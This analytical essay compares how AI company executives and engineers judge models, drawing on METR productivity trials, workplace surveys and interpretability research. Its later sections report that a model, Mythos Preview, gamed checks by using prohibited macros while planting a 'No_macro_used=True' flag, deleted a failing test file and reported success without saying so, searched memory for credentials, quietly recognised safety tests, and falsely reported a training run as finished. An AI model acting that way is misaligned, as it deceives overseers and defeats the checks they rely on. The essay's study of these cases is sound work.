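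The same formula gives Anthropic's figure of about 40 only if the exponent on labour is about 0.25 instead of 0.55. That is just below the range of 0.3 to 0.7 that the author considered at least somewhat plausible. Anthropic may have used a different model, or its "fourfold" may have meant something much weaker than everyone working four times as fast.

An engineer can't settle this from how quickly her code gets written, because the answer depends on how often other teams are waiting for chips and whether their ideas still work in larger experiments. The people who allocate computing power may know more about that than she does. METR's October investigation inside Anthropic doesn't show who was right in April, because staff were using newer models by October.

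### Claims that shrank

During the first weeks of internal use, some engineers at Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic investigated each claim and found a real contribution every time, but it was smaller than people had first thought or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. In others, credit became harder to assign once someone had reconstructed the full sequence of events.

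These claims came from inside the company, presumably from people who had watched the model work. They are perhaps the clearest evidence here that working closely with a model can mislead people about it. An engineer who sees the model produce a result may not know that a colleague proposed the approach a month earlier. Someone who can question both the engineer and the colleague is better placed to judge how much credit the model deserves.

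Engineers who work closely with a model also rely partly on what it writes about its own work. In one session that Anthropic described, Mythos Preview reported that a training run had finished because it had mistaken the target amount of training for the amount completed. The user suspected something was wrong and asked, but a more trusting user would have believed the false report despite working with the model directly.

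Anthropic acknowledged that it had followed up only positive claims, which biases the result, because nobody would have investigated whether an engineer who dismissed the model had underrated it. The company also had a reason to prefer modest conclusions, since crossing its threshold would have brought further obligations. Its strongest evidence came from interviews with the people behind the recent advances, who said AI had given them little help, but the company couldn't publish the details without revealing the research.

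### Developers who thought they were faster

Surveys can't show whether people are wrong about their own productivity unless somebody measures it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) measured it for 16 developers at METR in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. They listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each task. The developers recorded their time, and most also recorded their screens.

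The developers expected AI to reduce the time a task took by 24 per cent. When they finished, after months of experience with these tasks, they still believed it had reduced the time by 20 per cent. It had actually increased the time by 19 per cent.

The measured slowdown is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 2 to 39 per cent. It also applies to early-2025 tools and to experts working on code they knew very well, so it is weak evidence of how AI affects programmers now. METR (2025) was more confident in another lesson from the trial, that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up.

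People further from the work made even less accurate predictions. Becker and colleagues asked experts in economics and machine learning to predict the result, and on average they expected AI to cut the time by 39 and 38 per cent respectively. The prediction from the machine-learning experts, who included people from frontier AI companies, was 57 percentage points from the measured result, while the developers' forecast was 43 points away. So this trial also supports the distance view, although being closer to the work made the developers only somewhat less wrong.

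Engineers sometimes underestimate AI too. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's trial with an earlier one in which freelance developers wrote a small, self-contained program. Those with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished 56 per cent faster but guessed that it made them only about 35 per cent more productive. The two percentages don't measure quite the same thing, but these developers clearly underestimated how much Copilot helped them.

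METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the first. METR (2026) estimated that AI now made the returning developers 18 per cent faster and the new ones 4 per cent faster, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR also considers the data unreliable and the estimates probably too low, because developers' beliefs about AI affected who took part and which tasks they submitted. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

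Using AI on several tasks at once also made it harder to tell how long each one took. METR thought developers were probably getting more of a speed-up from AI by early 2026 than in the first trial, but it couldn't say how much. The developers who avoided working without AI may have been right about its value, but their choice made that nearly impossible to check.

### Are engineers' mistakes just easier to find?

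A defender of engineers could answer that we hear about their errors because their claims are specific enough to check. Somebody can test a developer's claim that AI saves 20 per cent of her time, but a chief executive's claim that AI will transform the company is too vague to test. Anthropic investigated its engineers' claims about Mythos Preview, but it didn't describe a similar investigation of its leaders' beliefs that month. On this argument, a long list of engineers' mistakes may be a sign of a healthy engineering culture.

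This point has considerable merit. It means none of the evidence here shows that engineers are wrong more often than executives. METR's trial included no executives, and the experts closest to that role were less accurate than the developers. The point also suggests that an executive should give more weight to an engineer's claim once somebody has tried to disprove it.

But a claim can be checkable without anyone having checked it. The developers in METR's trial had every opportunity to notice that AI was slowing them down, but only random assignment revealed it. Without the trial, their employers would have heard 16 experienced people agree that AI saved them a fifth of their time. The question about replacing a junior researcher is even harder to check, since the answer depends on what a model could do with tools that don't exist yet. Anthropic could talk to the people who gave surprising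 answers, but it couldn't test those answers with an experiment.

Anthropic corrected the claims about Mythos Preview within weeks, before it published its assessment. A correction weeks later would have been little help if the company had needed to decide on the day an engineer announced a breakthrough.

### If team matters more than rank

If engineers misjudge models too, someone's team and the task they have in mind should predict what they believe, and how wrong they are, better than their rank does. The company that makes Larch could test this with two teams, one that builds small internal tools and one that maintains an old system with a million lines of code. It would ask the engineers and managers on each team how much time Larch saves, then randomly allow or forbid its use on each of the next 200 tasks.

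Suppose the engineers and managers on the first team guess savings of 50 and 45 per cent, and those on the second guess 10 and 15. Their guesses then differ by at least 30 points between teams but by only five between ranks. If the trial finds savings of 60 per cent on the small tools and none on the old system, both ranks have underestimated Larch on one kind of task and overestimated it on the other. If managers on both teams instead guess 50 per cent while engineers guess 25, rank matters more than team, which would count against the view.

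The existing trials support the part of the prediction about tasks. Developers underestimated AI's help on a short, self-contained program and overestimated it on large, familiar projects. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's second trial, also found that the estimated speed-up varied with context, from about 5 to 25 per cent, though it used some assumptions that favoured high figures. The trials did not test the part about rank, because none of them compared engineers with the people in charge of them.

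Chief executives are harder to fit into such a test because they don't belong to any one team and each company has only one. The best option may be to ask the same executive about many tasks. Larch's chief executive might be more accurate than the interpretability researcher about customers' networks, where he has seen the trial results, and much less accurate about whether Larch can detect when it is being tested.

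## What surveys show about differences by rank

Researchers have asked leaders and staff the same questions about AI in several large surveys. Nearly all of these cover firms that buy AI, such as manufacturers, shops and banks. The answers differ by rank, though not always in the ways the headlines describe.

### Executives expect more but have seen less

The best-documented comparison comes from *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, economists working with central banks. They surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. In the United States and Britain, staff phoned the executives to confirm their jobs and did not pay them. This is a strength, because in earlier research that the paper cites, up to 80 per cent of respondents to some paid online surveys of specific groups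 were impostors.

In December 2025 the economists put the same questions to about 3,000 American employees. The employees estimated how AI had affected their employer's sales per employee and number of employees over the past three years, and how it would affect them over the next three. They chose from five answers, which the economists converted into percentages. For example, a small rise counted as 2.5 per cent and a large one as 7.5 per cent.

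| Average effect of AI on the respondent's firm | US executives | US employees |
|---|---|---|
| Sales per employee, past three years | +0.24% | +0.49% |
| Sales per employee, next three years | +2.25% | +0.92% |
| Number of employees, past three years | −0.09% | +0.33% |
| Number of employees, next three years | −1.19% | +0.45% |

Executives expected larger future productivity gains from AI than employees did, but reported smaller gains so far. Executives expected the gain over the next three years to be about nine times the gain over the last three, while employees expected it to be about twice as large. Greater enthusiasm for AI among executives doesn't explain this pattern by itself, because it should have raised their estimate of past gains above employees' too.

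The paper's summary compares the employees' forecast with the average for executives in all four countries, who expected to cut jobs by 0.7 per cent. Comparing only Americans widens the gap from about 1.1 percentage points to 1.6.

Executives probably have better information about jobs than their employees do, since they decide how many people to hire. British executives who expected AI to shrink their workforce thought that about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people, which current employees might not notice. Executives also see the sales figures, while a warehouse worker may not know her employer's sales per employee.

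It is less clear whether executives are better at forecasting what AI will do. Yotzov and colleagues cite executives' record of predicting their own firms' sales a year ahead. But in one of the paper's charts, a firm that expected 10 points more growth than another grew only about 5 points more on average. Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) reported that management's optimism about AI had no measurable link to productivity. The employees and executives also came from separate samples, so the survey can't show whether employees disagreed with their own bosses.

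### Time saved and enthusiasm

Senior people report saving more time with AI than frontline employees do. BCG, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, surveyed 11,749 white-collar workers in 14 markets for *AI at Work* (2026). Among those who used AI at least several times a week, 42 per cent of frontline employees, 52 per cent of managers and 60 per cent of leaders said it saved them a full workday or more each week.

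*AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a larger American survey, used answers from 20,275 workers and also found that reported savings rose steeply with seniority. But only 9 per cent of all workers said AI saved them eight or more hours a week, which is about a fifth of those who used it at least monthly. That is 22 points below BCG's figure for frontline employees, a bigger difference than the 18 points between BCG's frontline employees and leaders. The two surveys' figures aren't directly comparable, because *AI and Time at Work* covered every kind of job and counted less frequent users, but the difference shows that who a survey includes can affect its results more than rank does.

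Each person in these surveys was describing their own work. A director who spends the day reading reports may save eight hours while a technician who repairs lifts saves none. If both answers are accurate, they differ because of the jobs, not because of beliefs about AI. The answers may also be wrong, since METR's first trial found that developers could believe AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

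Questions about the future have the same problem, because respondents are making forecasts about different jobs. In BCG's survey, 65 per cent of managers and leaders and 52 per cent of frontline employees thought AI agents could do at least half of their job within three years. Lazer and colleagues found that 22 per cent of inexperienced workers who mostly follow instructions expected AI to have only a negative effect on their job over five years, compared with 9 per cent of those who set their organisation's strategy.

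*Employee Centricity in an AI World*, which Columbia Business School produced with BCG, surveyed 1,399 people in August 2025. It asked people at every rank to rate the same statement about employees, "Employees feel enthusiastic and optimistic about AI adoption in our organization." Of the executives, 76 per cent agreed, compared with 51 per cent of middle managers and 31 per cent of individual contributors (staff who manage nobody).

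The BCG Henderson Institute, the consultancy's research arm, described the 31 per cent as individual contributors' own enthusiasm and concluded that leaders were "more than two times off the mark." The survey's wording doesn't support this. Individual contributors were judging employees in general. In their answers to a separate question about how they personally felt about AI at their organisation, mentions of positive emotions came to 63 per cent. The 76 per cent is the share of executives who agreed that employees felt enthusiastic, not their estimate of how many employees did. If 60 per cent of a firm's staff liked AI, all its executives could reasonably agree that employees felt enthusiastic, and the result would be 100 per cent.

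A large difference remains in how people see their colleagues. Part of it may come from projection, since executives' own score for positive emotions was 96 per cent. Executives may also spend more time with staff who are enthusiastic, or who say they are in front of their boss.

Polls by companies selling AI products or training often report even wider gaps. *The AI Proficiency Report* (2026), from the company Section, found that 57 per cent of top executives but only 18 per cent of individual contributors said AI was widely integrated into their firm's work. Section says it surveyed 5,026 American knowledge workers, but not how it found them or how many were executives. Results like these deserve little weight until the companies publish their methods.

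### Why buyers are a poor guide to builders

Executives of ordinary firms have little in common with those of a frontier AI company. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nearly two-thirds of the British respondents were finance directors, and executives across the four countries used AI for an average of about 1.5 hours a week. The head of an AI company may have spent years training models and may use the newest one all day.

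Someone who uses a chatbot in an insurance office doesn't build, train or test it, so she has about as little involvement in building it as her chief executive does. Comparing her views with the executive's can't show whether building a system makes people less certain about it.

People who expect AI to transform the world are also more likely to join a company whose founders say it will, and engineers who come to disagree might leave before anybody surveys the staff. Executives and engineers at an AI company might therefore agree closely, but their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right.

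The questions that matter also differ. If we know how a retailer's staff expect AI to affect sales, we still know almost nothing about whether engineers and executives at an AI company agree on how often the hypothetical model Larch will switch off its log.

### What AI companies' staff have been asked

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*. On average, they said they used Claude in 59 per cent of their work and that it made them 50 per cent more productive. They estimated 28 and 20 per cent for a year earlier. But more than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work to Claude, and respondents may have interpreted "fully delegate" differently.

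Just over half of the respondents, 68, replied to posts in internal Slack channels. The researchers recruited the other 64 by messaging 207 people on 20 teams, a response rate of 31 per cent. People with strong feelings about Claude may have been more likely to answer. The answers weren't anonymous, and Anthropic acknowledged that staff might have exaggerated how much its product helped them.

Anthropic published no results by rank, but it did break down records of Claude Code use by team. Building new features accounted for 55 per cent of use on the team that does Claude's initial training, while the security team used the tool mostly to understand existing code. This gives some reason to expect engineers' beliefs to differ by team, but the study didn't cover executives' beliefs. The later surveys that Anthropic used to judge whether models had crossed its threshold didn't compare ranks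 either.

Two older studies asked about risk and safety. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Jonas Schuett and colleagues invited 92 experts from AI labs, universities and civil society to take a survey, and 51 replied. The respondents rated 50 statements about what labs should do, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". GovAI's *New Survey* reported broad agreement on many of the practices. But two people can agree that a lab should test its models for dangerous abilities and still disagree about what the tests will find. The survey measured prominent people's views on policy and wasn't designed to compare a lab's leaders with its staff.

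Gladstone AI, an American consultancy, collected estimates of catastrophic risk from AI lab employees for a 2024 report. According to Sumability's *AI Lab Workers Flag Safety Gaps as U.S. Policies Lag*, a brief online summary, employees worried that their companies gave safety too little priority and feared that speaking out would cost them influence. Without matching estimates from their executives, the employees' estimates can't show a gap between the two groups. The models they were discussing are also long out of date.

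Employees of different ranks at frontier AI companies signed a more recent petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, though it is not a survey. Fortune (2026) reported that it called for tools to deliberately slow the pace of automated AI development. A copy of the list of signatories made on 28 July 2026 had 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI (akrolsmir, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, were near the top of the list.

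These signatures suggest that worry isn't limited to junior staff. They can't show how common it is at each rank, because people who disagreed had nothing to sign and others may never have seen the statement. Nearly a quarter of the signatories, 267, withheld their names, so surveys that ask for names may miss some people's views.

### Lab leaders and the expert panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), from the Forecasting Research Institute, comes closer to a direct comparison, but it compares lab leaders with outside experts as well as technical staff. The panel includes computer scientists, economists and people who work at frontier AI companies. The vast majority of its forecasts fell far short of lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the leaders predicted human-level AI between 2026 and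 2029, and the panel expected it later.

This compares leaders' public statements with panellists' survey answers. The leaders were speaking in front of investors and regulators, and they chose which questions to answer. A chief executive on the panel might have given a later date. Pooling the experts also hides any difference between an engineer at a lab and an economist who has never trained a model.

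The panel's median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Alpöge and Claude solved one of these seven famous mathematical problems in November 2026, when they proved the Riemann hypothesis. If the median expert had spread that 60 per cent evenly over the forecast period, the chance of a solution by then would have been less than one in ten.

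The event makes the leaders' faster forecasts look better on this question, though it doesn't prove the 60 per cent forecast wrong. The experts also disagreed widely, which a headline about experts and lab leaders could easily hide. Wladawsky-Berger reported forecasts of 81 per cent from the most optimistic quarter of experts and 30 per cent from the least optimistic.

Such results need careful reading, as another of the panel's figures shows. The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A reader pointed out under *Introducing LEAP* that the experts had predicted what share of the panel would later say that the rapid scenario was the best match, and the institute corrected its report. An expert could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23 per cent of colleagues to call it rapid.

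### A survey that could find the gap

Nobody appears to have published a survey in which executives and engineers at one frontier lab answered the same question about the same model. The closest is Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, but the Responsible Scaling Officer judged whether the model could do a different job from the one the surveyed staff considered.

A proper survey wouldn't be difficult to design. At the company that makes Larch, it could begin with this question: "An outside tester will give the version of Larch dated 1 March, with its standard tools, 50 new practice networks. What is the chance that it breaks into at least 40?" Everyone would answer before the tester built the networks, so nobody could know the result. Another question could be how likely Larch is to switch off its log at least once in 1,000 runs on copies of customers' systems.

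Surveys have to ask executives and engineers identically worded questions, because small changes in wording can affect the answers a great deal. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, cited by Fortune, the typical machine-learning researcher put a 5 per cent chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. The typical answer was 10 per cent when the question specified loss of control of advanced AI as the cause, even though an outcome can't be more likely from one cause than from all causes combined. If executives had answered one version and engineers the other, the results would have looked like a gap in beliefs.

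A percentage is more useful than "likely" or "unlikely" because it can be scored afterwards. One common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose executives give a 90 per cent chance that the log stays on throughout, and engineers give 60 per cent. If it stays on, executives score 0.01 and engineers 0.16. If Larch switches it off even once, executives score 0.81 and engineers 0.36. A single result could be luck, so the survey would need perhaps twenty questions, covering Larch's failures as well as its abilities.

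A survey should also ask each group to guess the other's average answer. Suppose engineers put the chance of some serious failure at 30 per cent and executives put it at 5 per cent. If executives guess that engineers would also say 5, they probably never heard the warning. If they guess 30, they know about the engineers' worry and disagree with it. The Columbia survey asked executives about their employees' feelings but couldn't make this comparison because it had no matching figure from the employees themselves.

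The biggest obstacle is the small number of executives to survey. Suppose the company has 12 executives and 200 of its engineers reply, and answers within each group typically vary by about 20 percentage points. The difference between the two averages would have a margin of error of about 12 points, so the survey could easily miss a real gap of 10 points. If six similar companies ran the survey on their own models and pooled the differences, the margin would fall to about 5 points.

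Having so few executives also makes anonymity harder. If there are only two executives in product, results for that group would reveal almost exactly what each one said. The survey should therefore report executives as a single group and engineers by team, leaving out any team with fewer than, say, five replies. A university could run the survey and hold the individual answers. It could hand out single-use codes that record a person's rank and team but not their name, and publish each group's response rate so that readers can see how many people didn't reply.

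AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, has built something similar with Coventry University. Its anonymous survey is open to staff at six frontier labs and asks about safety concerns and barriers to raising them. People don't have to name their employer, and AIWI verifies them partly by asking trivial questions that only an insider could answer. Keeping people anonymous while checking who they are is awkward. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" in one place but says elsewhere that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. Sending the survey to a company's own staff list would make such checks unnecessary, provided the company never saw the answers.

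The survey would be more useful if the same people answered it again when the next model came out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes asking panellists to redo forecasts they first made in summer 2025. Repeating the questions at Larch's company would show whether executives and engineers had learned from their mistakes, and whether those who had been wrong had become less confident.

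## What executives and engineers believe about the inside of a model

An outside tester can check a forecast of how many networks the hypothetical model Larch will break into, but it is much harder to check an explanation of why Larch left its log on. Interpretability researchers are the best available judges, and they disagree about how much their tools reveal. One researcher suspects that Larch recognised the tests, but a colleague might study the same data and reject her explanation. The chief executive, who attributes the behaviour to a stable habit, can therefore disagree with the researcher without contradicting any established fact.

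### What researchers can read

A company can see every number inside its own model, including the activations, which are long lists of numbers the model produces as it processes text. Staff can record all of the activations, but working out what they mean is difficult.

Researchers first looked for neurons (the model's basic units) that each represented one thing, and they found some in image-recognition models. Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) describes a car detector that responded when wheel detectors below it were active. In language models, most neurons respond to a mix of unrelated things, because the model represents concepts as combinations of neurons. *The Story So Far*, a 2026 guide on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat" and neurons 1 and 3 together mean "chair". A model can therefore represent far more concepts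 than it has neurons, since 1,000 neurons can form 499,500 pairs.

To separate the concepts, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder. It learns to rewrite each list of activations as a much longer list, almost all zeros, from which it can rebuild the original. Each entry in the longer list is a feature. Researchers, or another AI model, label a feature by deciding what the passages that activate it most have in common. Amodei reported that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. But he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case Anthropic had found about 3 per cent at most.

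A feature's label is only a guess until researchers test it by steering, which means strengthening or suppressing the feature while the model runs and watching what changes. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

Transluce, an independent research lab, investigated why a small model had ranked 9.11 above 9.9. Activations associated with dates and Bible verses were strong as the model answered, which would help explain the error, since 11 September comes after 9 September. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, admire this work but point out that fixing such an error in a five-line program would have been trivial.

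Researchers can also trace some of the steps between a question and an answer. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates a feature for Dallas, then one for Texas, then one for Austin.

Some newer tools turn activations into English. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains how the company trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. A description counts as good if the rebuilt activation is close to the original. A chief executive can read these descriptions, but they may be wrong. One quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that didn't contain it. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes in the descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods.

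Researchers still can't fully explain how a large model reaches an answer. The features they identify inside a model are often vaguer than their labels. According to *The Story So Far*, a feature that seems to mean "God" may also respond to awe-inspiring passages or to text with no obvious connection, and different teams have produced different maps of the same model. Researchers also can't show that a model lacks something. If they search for deceptive intentions and find none, their tools may have missed them. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, asks in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025) how much of a model anyone would have to understand to rule out deception, and whether even 99.99 per cent would be enough.

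### The claim that the black box was open

In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote to the US president that advocates of AI safety rules often called models black boxes, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". Those who signed the statement included Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, and John Carmack, a programmer who runs an AI start-up. The firm later told the British Parliament the same thing, and Martin Casado, one of its partners, repeated the claim at a US Senate forum.

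Nanda replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the statement was false, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation." More than a year later, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and elsewhere, covered problems the field still hadn't solved.

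Casado eventually accepted that the claim was untrue. Carmack said he "hadn't proofread" the statement and called it "clearly incorrect", but added he didn't care much about the issue. Yudkowsky and Soares, who campaign against building superintelligent AI, knew of no correction sent to either government.

Investors fit the certainty trough well because they are committed to a technology that other people build. But Carmack's explanation suggests that at least one signatory had no real belief about internals. He probably agreed with the policy without reading the supporting claims closely. LeCun's signature shows that technical knowledge doesn't stop someone from endorsing such a claim, though it doesn't show what he believed. The episode is better evidence of how easily a false claim about internals can reach a government than of what investors think. An official can have someone test whether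 a model can pass a law exam, but no comparable test exists for whether researchers have "resolved" its opacity.

### Did PaLM teach itself Bengali?

In April 2023 the American television programme *60 Minutes* said that a Google program had adapted on its own when prompted in Bengali. The presenter, Scott Pelley, said the program "was not trained to know" the language. According to the CBS News transcript, *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, said that with very little prompting it could now "translate all of Bengali". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described a "black box" that people in the field didn't fully understand.

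The program was a language model called PaLM. BuzzFeed News reported that Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, had pointed out that Google's own paper listed Bengali as 0.026 per cent of PaLM's training data. The data contained 780 billion tokens (words or parts of words), so about 200 million of them were Bengali. Google answered that it had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. A spokesperson said that what PaLM had learned on its own was how to translate and answer questions.

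Pichai had made a stronger claim in 2022, when he said at a Google event that PaLM "has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English." In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023), Briakou, Cherry and Foster checked the training data with software that found passages mixing English with another language, then matched sentences that meant the same thing. It found more than 30 million pairs across 44 languages, including 43,046 for Bengali. The software may have mismatched some of them, but Pichai's claim was almost certainly wrong.

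The pairs' importance is less clear. Briakou and colleagues trained small versions of PaLM without the pairs they had detected. Removing the pairs made a model with 1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) much worse at translating common languages such as French into English, but the effect was smaller in a model with 8 billion. PaLM had 540 billion, so its ability in Bengali may have depended little on the pairs. Google's defence therefore has some merit, and part of the puzzle Pichai described was real.

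Briakou and colleagues wrote that such models had never seen "intentionally-included" translation examples. Pichai's claim left out that qualification, much as Kevin Weil's post about the Erdős problems left out the special meaning of "open". But their count came out a year after Pichai spoke. He may have misreported what the engineers told him, or the engineers may have made the same assumption because nobody had checked.

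An executive can also exaggerate how little is known about a model. A model that mysteriously teaches itself a language is more impressive than one trained on 200 million tokens of it, and Mitchell argued that belief in "magic" properties served Google's public relations. The model's inner workings were hard to understand, but Google could have learned a lot about its language ability by searching the training data.

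### The engineer who thought LaMDA was sentient

In 2022, Google executives rejected an engineer's confident claim that the company's chatbot system, LaMDA, was sentient, or able to feel. Blake Lemoine, a software engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation, came to believe this while testing LaMDA for discriminatory and hateful language. *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022) reported that in April he sent top executives a document called "Is LaMDA Sentient?" It quoted LaMDA describing a deep fear of being turned off.

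Lemoine's warning that LaMDA was sentient reached senior executives without anyone softening it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president, and Jen Gennai, the head of responsible innovation, investigated the claim and dismissed it. Google later put Lemoine on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy. Most specialists agreed with the executives. Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*, wrote that if AI researchers could agree on one thing, it was that Lemoine was wrong. Mitchell had once called him "Google's conscience", but when she read a shortened version of his document, she saw a computer program, not a person.

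Lemoine had spent months talking with LaMDA, but he didn't know its internals. "I know a person when I talk to it," he told Tiku. He said he had reached his conclusion as a priest, not a scientist, and had then tried to prove it by experiment. When Tiku asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no, and Lemoine said it was telling her what she wanted to hear. If both answers count as evidence of sentience, asking the question can't establish whether LaMDA is sentient. A model trained on human writing could also describe a fear of death without feeling one.

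Agüera y Arcas, one of the executives, had a similar experience to Lemoine's when talking to LaMDA but didn't accept Lemoine's conclusion. He wrote in *The Economist* that he had felt "the ground shift under my feet" and increasingly felt he was talking to something intelligent.

Google's executives had a better-supported view than Lemoine, though they may have been too sure of it. In the same broadcast in which Pichai spoke of a black box, Manyika said of Google's chatbots, "There's nobody there." By April 2026, Anthropic was writing that it remained deeply uncertain whether Claude had experiences that mattered morally. This suggests that examining models' internals hasn't yet settled the question, though it doesn't show that Lemoine was right about LaMDA, since Claude is a far more capable model.

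### Amodei's bet

Some executives stress how little they know. In his April 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that people outside the field were right to be alarmed that developers didn't understand their own creations, and called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology." Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, made similar admissions, according to Yudkowsky and Soares. The heads of three leading labs apparently agree with the specialists that no one fully understands today's models.

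They disagree more about how soon that will change. Amodei thought researchers were close to a breakthrough. He wrote that he would bet strongly on them having an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, a scan that could reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced models. Anthropic's nearer-term goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

Nanda answered the following month that he used to hold a similar view but now saw interpretability as one useful safeguard among several. He doubted that it or any other current approach could make superintelligent AI safe with high reliability. Wiblin, who interviewed him, reported that Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. In December, Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team was giving up on complete reverse-engineering in favour of work it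 could test on current models.

This disagreement is between an executive at one company and a specialist at another, so it doesn't show a gap inside Anthropic, whose own researchers may share Amodei's optimism. Amodei also had reasons to sound hopeful. In his essay, he invited researchers to apply for jobs and said Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage.

With 2027 less than a month away, the published evidence falls well short of Anthropic's goal. In a test described in May 2026, Anthropic gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 a hidden motive that produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Auditors then tried to find the motive without seeing the data used to plant it. They succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the tool that turns activations into English, and less than 3 per cent of the time without it.

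The test covered only one planted motive in one model, and auditors had won earlier versions of this game by tracing the habits back to the training data. Amodei's essay also predicted that such tools would become a key part of testing the most capable models. This has partly come true, as Anthropic used them to check Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview before deployment.

### Rule-breaking that the written reasoning left out

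Models' written reasoning has become a weaker guide to what they compute. In one training example from Anthropic's study of Mythos Preview, the model had to complete a task without using macros, which are small automated scripts. It used them anyway and added an unused variable, "No_macro_used=True", to its code. The model didn't mention a grader in its written reasoning, but the English descriptions of its activations included "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics".

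In the other example, the instructions prohibited changes to test files. The model broke a test that had passed before, so it deleted the test file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. It had written that removing a file was different from modifying one. A feature linked to knowingly breaking rules was active as it did this. For about a tenth of the tokens, the English descriptions referred to a grader that the written reasoning never mentioned.

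However, Anthropic found no feature for awareness of a grader, and suspected that its autoencoder was too small to have learned one. That explanation is plausible, but the descriptions could also have been partly invented. The company didn't test whether the hidden signs affected the model's behavior in either example. It called the phenomenon rare, and it ran these analyses on early versions of the model.

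A feature's name can also mislead. In another case, Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials it didn't have, while a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active. Strengthening this feature made the model more likely to stop and refuse, though the label might suggest the opposite. Suppressing it also reduced the searching, because the model went back to ordinary methods. A feature with an alarming name may therefore be part of what restrains a model.

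Anthropic has run an experiment close to the one that might settle the argument about Larch. In simulated safety tests, 7.6 per cent of Mythos Preview's turns showed signs that it had recognised a test, usually without saying so, compared with about 0.3 per cent in real coding sessions at Anthropic. Researchers then suppressed the patterns linked to this recognition in an early version and repeated the tests. Misbehaviour rose moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with people trying to misuse it. Deception and power-seeking changed little, and the model still misbehaved less than two older Claude models did without suppression.

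If Larch gave the same result, the researcher would be right that recognising tests improved its behaviour, and the chief executive would be right that most of its good behaviour didn't depend on recognising them. But as *The Story So Far* points out, nobody knows whether the suppression removed nearly all of the model's awareness of being tested or hardly any, so even this experiment might not settle the disagreement.

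### From an activation to a release decision

A finding about a model's internals goes through several people and programs before it reaches an executive. For Mythos Preview, software sampled transcripts from training and flagged those in which worrying features were unusually active. Anthropic used Claude to sort the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded the groups with mundane explanations, such as a model only reading about deception. Researchers then read the most worrying groups. The system card devotes about thirty pages to internals, but its summary of the release decision says only that the overall risk from misaligned models was very low, though higher than for previous models.

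An executive can read a summary such as "very low" in a second but might need days to question it. A slightly longer summary could overstate or understate the problem. "The model secretly planned to fool its grader" leaves out that nobody tested whether the hidden signs affected its behaviour. Someone who had read only the model's written text could honestly report, "We found no worrying reasoning about graders."

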